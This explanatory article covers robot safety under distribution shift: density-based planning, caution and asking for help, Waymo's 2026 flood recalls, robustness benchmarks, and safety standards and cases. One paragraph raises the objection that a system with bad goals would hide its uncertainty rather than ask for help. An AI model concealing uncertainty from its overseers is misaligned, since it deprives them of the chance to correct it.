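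Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by scoring each action by the least familiar moment on the best path that follows it. If s′ is the next state, the score G starts at −log P(s, a), and the program repeatedly updates it:

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

A high score means the robot will have to pass through something rare. In the example, going left gets the score for a density of 0.01 and going right gets the score for 0.2, so the rule now forbids the left turn. The team proved that if the scores are exact, a robot that starts within the limit can stay within it indefinitely.

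How far a robot can move while staying in familiar states depends on the kind of data it was trained on. In one example, a system spirals outwards unless something corrects it. When the training data came from random actions, the system could stay in highly familiar states only within a very small region. That region was almost as large as the one the data covered when the data came from a controller that kept correcting the spiral. A robot should therefore practise recovering during training, so that the states it passes through as it recovers are familiar.

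The limit needs tuning. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes a simulated one-legged robot that fell over when the limit was too loose, stood still when it was too strict, and hopped to its target when it was in between. Kang also points out that the scores come from a learned model, which can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Errors in the scores weaken the proven guarantee.

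This kind of planning controls the shifts that a robot causes by its own actions, such as driving more aggressively than it did in training. It does not control shifts caused by rain, because the scores rely on the robot correctly predicting which state each action leads to, and on a wet floor those predictions are wrong. The robot plans a path through familiar states but slides off it. If the robot cannot detect the water, rolling towards a person at 1.5 m/s also looks entirely familiar to it.

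### Caution as a general habit

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that AI systems should learn to recognise unfamiliar situations in general and respond cautiously, by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action. Plaut rejects three alternatives. Training on every possible situation is impossible because the world keeps changing. A system can't be relied on to always generalise correctly because training data can be ambiguous. For example, if a coffee-making robot is trained only on clear worktops, nothing in its data indicates whether breaking a vase matters. Constant human supervision takes too many people, and they may react too slowly.

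Detecting unfamiliar conditions is the weak point. Plaut and collaborators trained an agent in CoinRun, the platform game from earlier sections, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They let the agent ask a better-trained one to take over. Disagreement among several networks and a detector based on distance from the training data did no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked better, and so did a rule that asked with a fixed chance at every step. The fixed-chance rule works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer and so has more chances to ask. Wasting time in CoinRun is harmless, but a corridor robot that misjudges the floor may hit somebody before it has taken unusually long.

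Some theory also supports caution. If a single mistake can be permanent, an agent cannot learn safely by trying everything. Plaut and collaborators proved that an agent with a mentor to ask can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Without a mentor, an agent can still learn by exploring outwards from familiar situations and declining to act in very unfamiliar ones. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that similar situations call for similar behaviour or give similar rewards. An invisible film on the floor breaks the second assumption, because the robot cannot tell a wet floor from a dry one, yet the consequences are very different.

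Systems that follow written instructions may be easier to make cautious. In another experiment, the group told 12 language models that they must quit a task if they could not rule out harm. Across 144 simulated tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment did not compare this with a general instruction to be careful, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit. Quitting is also simpler for a program than for a robot moving at 1.5 m/s.

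One objection is that a system with bad goals would hide its uncertainty instead of asking for help. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but presents the approach as part of training a system to have good goals, not as a way to catch one that already has bad ones. The corridor robot has no motive to hide anything, so the more serious objection in its case is that somebody has to answer its requests for help.

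If a remote operator takes 5 seconds to respond, the robot travels 7.5 m at full speed, so it has to slow down or stop while it waits. If each robot makes 60 crossings an hour, the monitor raises a false alarm on 9% of them, and each call takes two minutes, one operator could look after only about five robots. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy a system in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision, though commercial pressure may lead companies to do it anyway. Rain makes the staffing problem worse because it affects every robot in the building at once, as a storm affects a whole fleet of driverless taxis. The calls would then arrive together, when a slow response is most dangerous.

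## What happened when driverless taxis met flooded roads in 2026?

The corridor robot cannot slide into anybody if it stays parked while the floor is wet. Engineers can require this by narrowing the robot's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a system is approved to operate. Waymo relied heavily on this method in 2026, after its driverless taxis drove into floodwater in Texas and Georgia.

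### Limits by weather, map and time

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published, covers the flood recall. In it, Waymo refers to the "approved scope of operation" of its driving system, which is in effect an operational design domain. Waymo narrowed that scope on 20 April 2026 by adding weather-related controls, changing the maps its cars use, and restricting driving at times and places where flooding was more likely on faster roads. The corridor engineers could set the same kinds of limit.

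| Limit | In the corridor | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Park the robot when the forecast predicts rain | The forecast, early enough to act on |
| Map | Drive slowly in the 5 m nearest the door | The estimate of how far water spreads |
| Time | Run only in hours when the door is locked | The timetable, and people's respect for it |

A map limit can add little delay. If water never spreads more than 5 m from the door, the robot can cover that stretch at 1.08 m/s and the other 25 m at 1.5 m/s. It then crosses in about 21 s, instead of 28 s at the lower speed throughout. The rule needs no forecast and works even if the water is invisible. But people's wet shoes may carry water farther, and the robot would meet that water at full speed.

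A list of exclusions, such as "not in the rain", covers only hazards that somebody thought of. Making permission depend on a measurement can cover more. For example, the engineers could allow 1.5 m/s only if a test slide in the empty corridor within the past hour gave a friction coefficient of at least 0.38. A floor with a film of cleaner residue would fail that test even if nobody had anticipated the residue. Waymo's changes in April were exclusions for conditions with a raised risk of flooding.

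### The car that slowed down and drove in

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was injured. Another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the same city earlier that month. The recall report's chronology begins on 20 April and omits that event.

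The car detected the water, so its perception worked at least in part, but it may have misjudged the depth. The Star's *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (2026) reports that the software struggles to detect depth.

The defect Waymo reported is that, on faster roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane. Slowing down is a good response to poor grip but not to deep water. At 1.08 m/s, the corridor robot can stop safely on a wet floor, but a puddle that would flood its motors at 1.5 m/s will probably flood them at 1.08 m/s too. Driving more slowly gives the sensors more time to measure the water, but this helps only if the vehicle stops when the depth is still unclear.

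The more harm stopping could do, the more unclear the situation should be before a robot stops. Suppose the corridor robot loses 60 points if it waits a minute for somebody to check a puddle, and 1,000 if it drives in and ruins its motors. It should wait whenever the chance that the puddle is too deep is above 6%. On a 40 mph road, another vehicle may hit a stationary car from behind, so the threshold for stopping there should be higher. That could be why the defect affected only faster roads, but this is a guess.

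Another possibility is that the car detected the flood too late to stop before reaching it. From 40 mph, the stopping formula gives a distance of about 23 m on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 33 m if water lowers the coefficient by 30%. Waymo's report does not give the distance at which the car detected the flood, so we cannot tell whether a full stop would have kept it out of the water.

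Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its recall report. The case shows unfamiliar weather defeating a driverless car's safeguards, but it does not prove a gap in the training data. The fault could equally lie in a threshold that an engineer set by hand, or in how the software ranks dangers. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blames the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water, but the recall report does not confirm this.

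The flood was not strictly an unforeseen shift. The software could detect floodwater, so somebody had considered flooding, and Waymo's simulator can generate a flooded street.

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis over risk of entering flooded roads*, the company said it was working on "additional software safeguards" and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. It also pointed out that the car was empty and no one was hurt. The lack of injuries was partly luck, since the same software also drove cars with passengers.

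### A recall without a finished fix

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, and none had to go to a workshop. Waymo had applied the new limits to every one on 20 April, before it filed the report in early May. In the report, Waymo calls these limits an "interim remedy" and says the final one is still in development. The report describes no change to what a car does once it has reached a flood.

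The Next Web wrote that a "software patch" had failed when another car drove into water in May. Quartz (2026) more precisely described the update as a stopgap that restricted driving in risky areas and periods. Waymo had not finished developing a better reaction to water, so it is unknown whether that would also have failed.

NHTSA replied on 11 May with a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that lists "Remedy Not Supplied" among the outstanding items and requires an amended report describing the remedy. This looks like an administrative request, not a judgement that the interim limits were inadequate. There is no public sign of an amended report as of early December 2026, though a recent filing could be hard to find. The flood recall therefore still seems to rely on operating limits.

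Waymo did describe a software remedy for a different problem, which was that its cars were entering freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the updated software recognises these zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

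California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. On 20 November it announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

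None of these later actions concerns floods, and regulators do not appear to have published any findings about the flood defect since the May letter. The construction cases suggest that a flood remedy, if Waymo files one, should not count as proof that the cars are safe around water.

### Atlanta: water before the warning

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio accident, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck, this time during storms in Atlanta. According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo uses those alerts to plan its operations.

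The Next Web reported that Waymo told the BBC it was also monitoring forecasts and live weather conditions. Its monitoring did not keep this car off the street.

An official alert is a poor trigger for this purpose. It covers a wide area, but the depth of water on a particular street depends on its drains and slope. Forecasters also have to balance the risk of missing a flood against the risk of alarming the public too often, and the balance they choose may not suit a fleet of driverless cars.

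In the earlier corridor example, 200 of the 10,000 crossings were wet, and the robot had 20 collisions at full speed. If engineers parked the robot whenever rain was forecast, and the forecast gave warning of four in five wet crossings, the robot would still make 40 wet crossings and have four collisions. If the forecast also wrongly predicted rain for 5% of the dry crossings, the robot would miss 490 crossings it could have made safely.

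The four remaining collisions happen when everyone expects a dry floor and the robot is driving at full speed. A weather limit reduces how often a robot meets water, but it doesn't help when the robot meets water anyway. In those cases Waymo needed the car to stop, and it had not finished that part of the remedy.

When one car in a fleet detects a flood, the operator can close that street on every other car's map. This would not have helped the first car to arrive, and it works only if that car detects that the water is impassable.

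It is also unclear whether the April limits were meant to cover the Atlanta street. They concerned faster roads, and neither TTNews nor The Next Web gives the street's speed limit. The two outlets also don't report whether the car detected the water, so the Atlanta incident is good evidence of a failed trigger but not of a second failure like the one in San Antonio.

Waymo responded by extending its weather restrictions to whole cities. By 21 May it had paused service in five of the 11 cities where it carried paying passengers: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, where service had been suspended since late April. Press counts vary, and The Star mentions only Atlanta and San Antonio.

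Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term. He argued that a taxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He expects Waymo to need more training, simulation and data from such conditions, probably including a lot of supervised driving. His view of what a fix would take is reasonable, but it is not evidence that missing data caused the accidents.

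### San Francisco: a stop in the wrong place

On the morning of 18 November, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. At about 10:20, a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. Two lanes were under water, and the car blocked one of the few that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street but links no regulator's document to the case.

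Stopping in front of the water is better for passengers than driving into it, but these stops are not evidence that Waymo had fixed the defect from April. That defect concerned faster roads, and Waymo's cars may always have stopped for floods on city streets.

The stop on Oak Street moved part of the danger to other drivers, who had to wait or use deeper lanes. The corridor robot could cause the same trouble if it halted on the only dry strip of floor, because people would have to walk through the water to get around it. A safe fallback therefore has to include a place to stop, which the robot needs to choose before water or traffic leaves it no room to move.

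Repeated stops can also be a problem for passengers. One rider, Edward Frazer, wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. This is only one account, but the earlier corridor figures make his guess plausible. In that example, one operator can look after about five robots when 9% of crossings lead to a two-minute call. If every crossing led to a call, each robot would make about 20 crossings an hour instead of 60 and need 40 minutes of an operator's time. One operator could then look after only one robot, or two operators could share three.

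Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m., roughly 40 minutes after the Oak Street stop. According to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), the company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before stopping them. So unlike in Atlanta, Waymo had warning. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck but does not protect those still driving.

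Some human drivers got stuck too. Barmann wrote that firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars by floodwater at about 10:35 that morning. A fair comparison would need the rate at which driverless and human-driven cars get stuck per trip during a flood. The Next Web reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, but dividing the reported strandings by that total would understate the risk in a flood, because nearly all of those trips took place on roads that were not flooded.

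### Pausing before the storm arrives

Waymo responded sooner five days later. On the evening of Sunday 22 November, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the company had agreed to suspend service before the heavy rain and king tides (the year's highest tides) expected that week (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday and had no fixed end, according to Barmann (2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

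Suspending service before a forecast storm is the most dependable kind of weather limit, because the car does not have to recognise water, judge its depth or find somewhere to stop. Starting early probably also meant that few cars were carrying passengers when they had to leave the road. But this approach depended on a large storm being forecast well in advance. A sudden downpour like the one in Atlanta might still arrive while the cars are on the road.

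A pause also has risks that do not appear in the operator's safety record. People who would have taken a driverless taxi may drive themselves or walk through the same storm, and if they drive into a flooded street, the accident is attributed to them rather than to Waymo. To find out whether its pauses make people safer, an operator would have to compare the risk in its own cars with the risk of whatever its passengers do instead.

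## What can tests show before deployment?

Suppose the corridor robot makes 300 crossings without hitting anybody. Its collision rate need not be zero, because a robot that hits somebody on one crossing in a thousand has a 74% chance of passing the same test. If the true failure rate is p and the crossings are independent, the chance of n clean crossings is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the largest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time:

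p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot makes 300 crossings without an accident, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is no more than about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for doctors, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It recommends the rule especially to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient.

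With a 1% collision rate and 60 crossings an hour for ten hours a day, the robot would hit six people a day. To show with the same confidence that it hits somebody less than once a year, the engineers would need three years of operation without a collision. If they changed the policy in that time, they would have to start counting again.

### What dry trials show about rain

The 1% bound covers only conditions like those in the trials. Suppose all 300 crossings were dry, and that 5% of crossings are wet in the rainy season. The trials set no limit on the failure rate in the wet, so the overall bound is

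0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Nearly all of this bound comes from rain, which was not tested. Another 2,700 dry crossings without a failure would lower it only to 5.1%. Adding 60 crossings in the rain instead, also without a failure, would lower it to about 1.2%, although the confidence that the dry and wet bounds both hold would then be closer to 90%.

The engineers could instead spread 300 trials evenly over the season, so that about 15 are wet. If all 300 are clean, the overall bound is again 1%, and the engineers don't need to know how often it rains to calculate it. But the bound on the wet failure rate, based on only 15 crossings, is 18%. The fast policy hits somebody on one wet crossing in ten, because somebody is in its way that often, so it has a 21% chance of completing all 15 without a collision.

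The trials may also not be independent. Three hundred crossings on one afternoon share the same floor, light and weather, so they are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on other days.

A deliberate test exposes the fault much more quickly. If the engineers wet the floor and put a foam dummy in the robot's path, the robot hits the dummy on the first run. The test does not measure the injury rate, which also depends on how often it rains and how often people are in the way.

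### Changing the conditions on purpose

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. Many vision-language-action models now succeed on nearly all of them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests how well such models do when conditions change. It has 22 fixed shifts that are set before the robot starts, such as a moved camera, extra objects or a reworded instruction. Another 20 shifts occur mid-task, such as when the target moves, a camera cuts out, or the arm loses the object it was carrying.

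The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks, and every policy did much worse under both types of shift. Success rates fell by an average of about 32 percentage points under fixed shifts and 26.5 under mid-task shifts. The table shows results for six of the vision-language-action models.

| Model | Normal conditions | Fixed shifts | Mid-task shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 71% | 77% |
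| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 59% | 65% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 61% | 66% |
| π₀.₅ | 93% | 67% | 74% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90% | 60% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 65% | 34% | 36% |

MolmoAct2 and OpenVLA-OFT score almost the same in normal conditions but about 12 points apart under distribution shift, so a score from normal conditions is a poor guide to robustness. In some examples, a model made its usual grasping movement even after the researchers had removed the target object. The researchers caution that this does not prove the models had memorised their movements.

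The averages also hide large differences between shifts. When an instruction was reworded, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at least 80% of the time, but under a fixed change in timing, such as a delay, 15 of the 17 succeeded 5% of the time or less. A benchmark with more rewordings and fewer delays would make the same policies look far more robust. To estimate how often a robot will fail in use, engineers also need to know how often it will encounter each shift.

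### When two shifts occur together

A policy can cope with two shifts separately and fail when they coincide. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on combinations of shifts. In one combination, the researchers changed both an object's colour and how it fitted into its container. The policies succeeded 87–99% of the time when only the colour changed and 70–88% when only the fit changed. With both changes, they succeeded 9–13% of the time, compared with the 63–87% expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

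That collapse may partly reflect the test itself. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and always failed at the other seven would score 12.5%, so the combination may have made most tasks nearly impossible. Other combinations did much less harm. The policies still succeeded 75–87% of the time with a new object colour, table texture and lighting together.

At 1.1 m/s in the corridor, the robot can stop in time on a wet floor, or on a dry floor after missing one image. If the floor is wet and the robot also misses one image, it hits the person at about 0.5 m/s. Engineers who tested each condition separately would have approved 1.1 m/s.

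Testing every combination of shifts soon becomes impractical. The benchmark's 42 shifts form 861 pairs and 11,480 sets of three, not counting different levels of severity, and the researchers tested 20 combinations.

### Measuring success under shift on real robots

A simulated test can share the errors of the simulator that trained the robot. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model used to evaluate a policy is good evidence only if it is independent enough of that policy and covers the conditions of use. The corridor robot, for example, would pass any number of tests in the dry simulator that trained it. Trials on real robots avoid this problem, but they are slow, so their samples tend to be small.

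Fine-tuning a general vision-language-action model on a few dozen demonstrations can teach it a task but make it less robust to changes in the scene. *RAFT* (Grover, Kolobov and Shah, 2026) adds a stage before the fine-tuning. Another AI model labels the demonstration images with the relevant objects, their positions and the arm's path. The robot's model learns to predict these labels by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The researchers then freeze those parameters and train most of the rest of the model on the demonstrated movements.

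They gave a one-armed robot 50 demonstrations of picking up toys and putting them in a bowl, then changed the scene.

| Scene | Trials per method | Plain fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 30 | 60% | 63% |
| New toy colours | 24 | 33% | 83% |
| Distracting objects | 24 | 25% | 75% |
| Different tabletop | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| All three shifts together | 68 | 28% | 75% |

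The last row pools the three shifts above it, and the difference between the methods there is too large to be due to chance. However, RAFT did better in the changed scenes than in the original one, which suggests luck or easier trials, so the exact figure of 75% deserves little weight. On a two-armed robot that had to open a box and put a toy inside, RAFT succeeded 70% of the time and plain fine-tuning 35%. In simulated picking and placing, RAFT succeeded only slightly more often than plain fine-tuning, 83% to 80%, while training on the labels and movements at the same time succeeded 63% of the time.

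Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, combined real and simulated training. They first trained each model on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The model then practised in the simulator by trial and error while training minimised

L = L_RL + β × L_real

where L_RL favours actions that earn more simulated reward, L_real measures how far the model's actions differ from the real demonstrations, and β sets the balance. The second term keeps the model from forgetting what it learned from real data. The team tested the results on a real arm that placed objects, pushed cubes, and opened and closed a drawer.

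| Training | OpenVLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 9% | 27% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 40% | 46% |
| Both, then practice in simulation | 64% | 66% |

These averages come from one trained model per method and task, so repeating the training could change them. The team also tested π₀.₅ with unfamiliar objects and with starting positions that differed from the usual one by 5 cm and 30°. The full method still had the highest success rate, and its rate fell the least. Removing the real demonstrations from both stages cut the full method's success rate with π₀.₅ on the placing task from 81% to 6%.

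Real-world success generally rose with simulated success as training went on. A simulated test can therefore help engineers choose between versions of a policy even when its success rates are wrong, at least in conditions that the simulator represents reasonably well.

### Why task success is not a measure of safety

None of these tests includes rain, and most changes in physics are missing too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* never varies mass or friction, even when it changes the table's texture. When the arm drops something, the simulator moves the object to a new place without simulating the fall. RAFT's real-robot tests mainly changed what the camera saw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not fully capture variations in friction. High scores in these studies are therefore much stronger evidence about how a robot handles observation shift than about how it handles slippery floors.

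The studies also measure task completion rather than injuries. Shi and colleagues judged whether the robot finished the task, regardless of how well it moved, so an arm that knocked someone's hand aside before closing a drawer would still count as successful.

Suppose one robot completes all 100 of its trips along a wet corridor but hits ten people, while another gives up on 30 of its 100 trips and hits nobody. If success means reaching the far end, the first scores 100% and the second 70%. Training or choosing a robot by that score would favour the dangerous one.

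A safety test should record collisions separately, along with their speed and the distance to spare when there is no collision. The dry trials would show that the robot stops with 0.14 m to spare, and the stopping formula then gives 0.38 as the lowest friction coefficient at which it can stop in time. If one test slide on the wet floor gives a coefficient of 0.25, which is below that minimum, engineers can predict a collision. They could not predict it from knowing only that 300 dry crossings had no collisions. The prediction depends on the formula's accuracy, so the engineers should still check it with a dummy.

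### Looking for hazards nobody listed

Hazard analysis starts with a possible harm and works back to its causes. The corridor robot could hit somebody if it brakes too late or too weakly, or if the floor has too little grip. Engineers can therefore test it on low-grip floors even if they haven't thought of cleaner residue. They would be less likely to find a hazard that causes harm in a way they had not considered, such as false reflections of people in the film of residue.

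For driverless cars, the ISO standard for road vehicles mentioned earlier, ISO 21448, provides a framework for this work. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a weakness in the system becomes dangerous. They can then change the system, restrict where it operates, or have it hand control to a person. ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, which would look like this in the corridor:

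| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry floor at 1.5 m/s | A wet floor at 1.5 m/s |
| Unknown | A new poster that turns out not to affect the robot | A slick film of cleaner residue |

If the engineers discover the film, it moves from unknown to known, and a remedy would move it from hazardous to safe. They can't fill in the unknown row in advance, because any condition they could list there is already known.

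Tests can estimate how often new kinds of unexpected event will occur. Suppose that in 1,000 supervised crossings, testers log five kinds of unexpected event that each happened once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then puts the chance that the next crossing brings a new kind at about 5 in 1,000. This works only if the next crossing takes place in similar conditions, so a log from a dry month cannot predict how often new kinds of event will occur in the first storm.

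The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO lists it as due for revision. According to *Road vehicles*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, work on a second edition began in October 2025 and had reached a working draft by July 2026. ISO is also drafting a version for diggers and similar machines, *Earth moving machinery*.

### Writing down the case for safety

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, asks developers for a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The corridor engineers might start with the claim that the robot always stops before it reaches anybody, then divide it into parts:

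| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| It detects people in time | Tests with a clean lens | No tests with drops on the lens |
| It brakes at least 0.30 m away | Logs from 300 dry crossings | No allowance for a missed image |
| The floor's friction is at least 0.38 | A dry measurement of 0.70 | No wet measurement |

Engineers can use each gap to decide what to test before anyone gets hurt. But a safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong. If nobody realises that the argument depends on the floor's grip, the third row will be missing and the other two may look complete. An independent reviewer who knows about floors could be more useful here than another hundred trials.

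*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that highly automated cars need a safety case in addition to ISO 21448 and the older standard for faulty components. The latest edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's calendar entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an April meeting on proposals that include an example safety case.

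UL 4600 covers farm machines and small drones as well as cars, but another standard, UL 3300, is closer to the corridor robot because it covers service robots in public places. In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced its first UL 3300 certificate for a robot designed for public places, Tally, which scans shop shelves.

### Releasing the robot in stages

Some hazards will appear only in use, so engineers can limit how many people the robot could hurt before they notice. Suppose an unforeseen film causes a collision on one crossing in 10,000, and the operator needs a day to recognise the problem and stop the robots. In that time, one robot making 600 crossings a day would have 0.06 collisions on average, and a fleet of 100 would have six.

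ISO 21448 supports this approach. Its contents list shows separate chapters on the decision to release a vehicle and on monitoring it afterwards. The corridor engineers could start with foam dummies, then let the robot drive among people with a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, and later raise the limit to 1.08 m/s and then 1.5 m/s.

A clean record at one stage does not show that the next is safe, so a winter without collisions at 1.08 m/s is no evidence that the robot can run safely at 1.5 m/s. Engineers who count only collisions may first learn of the danger when someone is injured, but logging how far the robot slides lets them calculate the longer stopping distance before they raise the speed limit.

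The length of each stage should also depend on the conditions the robot has met rather than on how much time has passed. After three months without rain, none of the wet-weather testing has been done, however many crossings the robot has made.

### Is a tested shift still unforeseen?

A test can include shifts that the robot's designers did not foresee if a separate team chooses them and keeps them secret until the design is final. The test is still limited to shifts that this team can foresee, but the results estimate how well the method copes with conditions that its designers did not prepare for.

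Testing a robot on new tasks does not show how it would handle a new kind of shift. In one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiment, researchers trained π₀.₅ on five families of shift and tested it on the same families in different tasks. Average success rose from 48% to 70%. It rose from 20% to 96% with obstacles in the arm's path, but only from 8% to 21% with changes to the camera. Robustness to a known family can therefore carry over to new tasks, though some families are much harder than others.

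To find that out, the researchers could train on four families and test on the fifth, repeating this until each family has been left out once. The corridor engineers could likewise train with blurred images, glare, pushes and weak brakes, then test on a slippery floor that the training team knew nothing about.

The number of kinds of shift tested matters more here than the number of runs, because a thousand runs on one slippery floor still test only one kind. Suppose a robot passes tests on three held-out kinds, drawn at random from all those it could meet. By the exact version of the rule of three, at 95% confidence, up to 63% of all kinds could still make it fail. Passing tests on 42 kinds would lower that bound to about 7%. In practice the bound could be worse, because testers choose shifts they can imagine and reproduce, and a deployed robot can meet others.

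A held-out shift also loses its value once the designers see the result and change the robot in response. The same can happen to a public benchmark. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes 39,390 training examples of its shifts, applied to other tasks. These should help developers build more robust robots, but as developers train on them, high scores will increasingly reflect preparation for the benchmark's 42 shifts.
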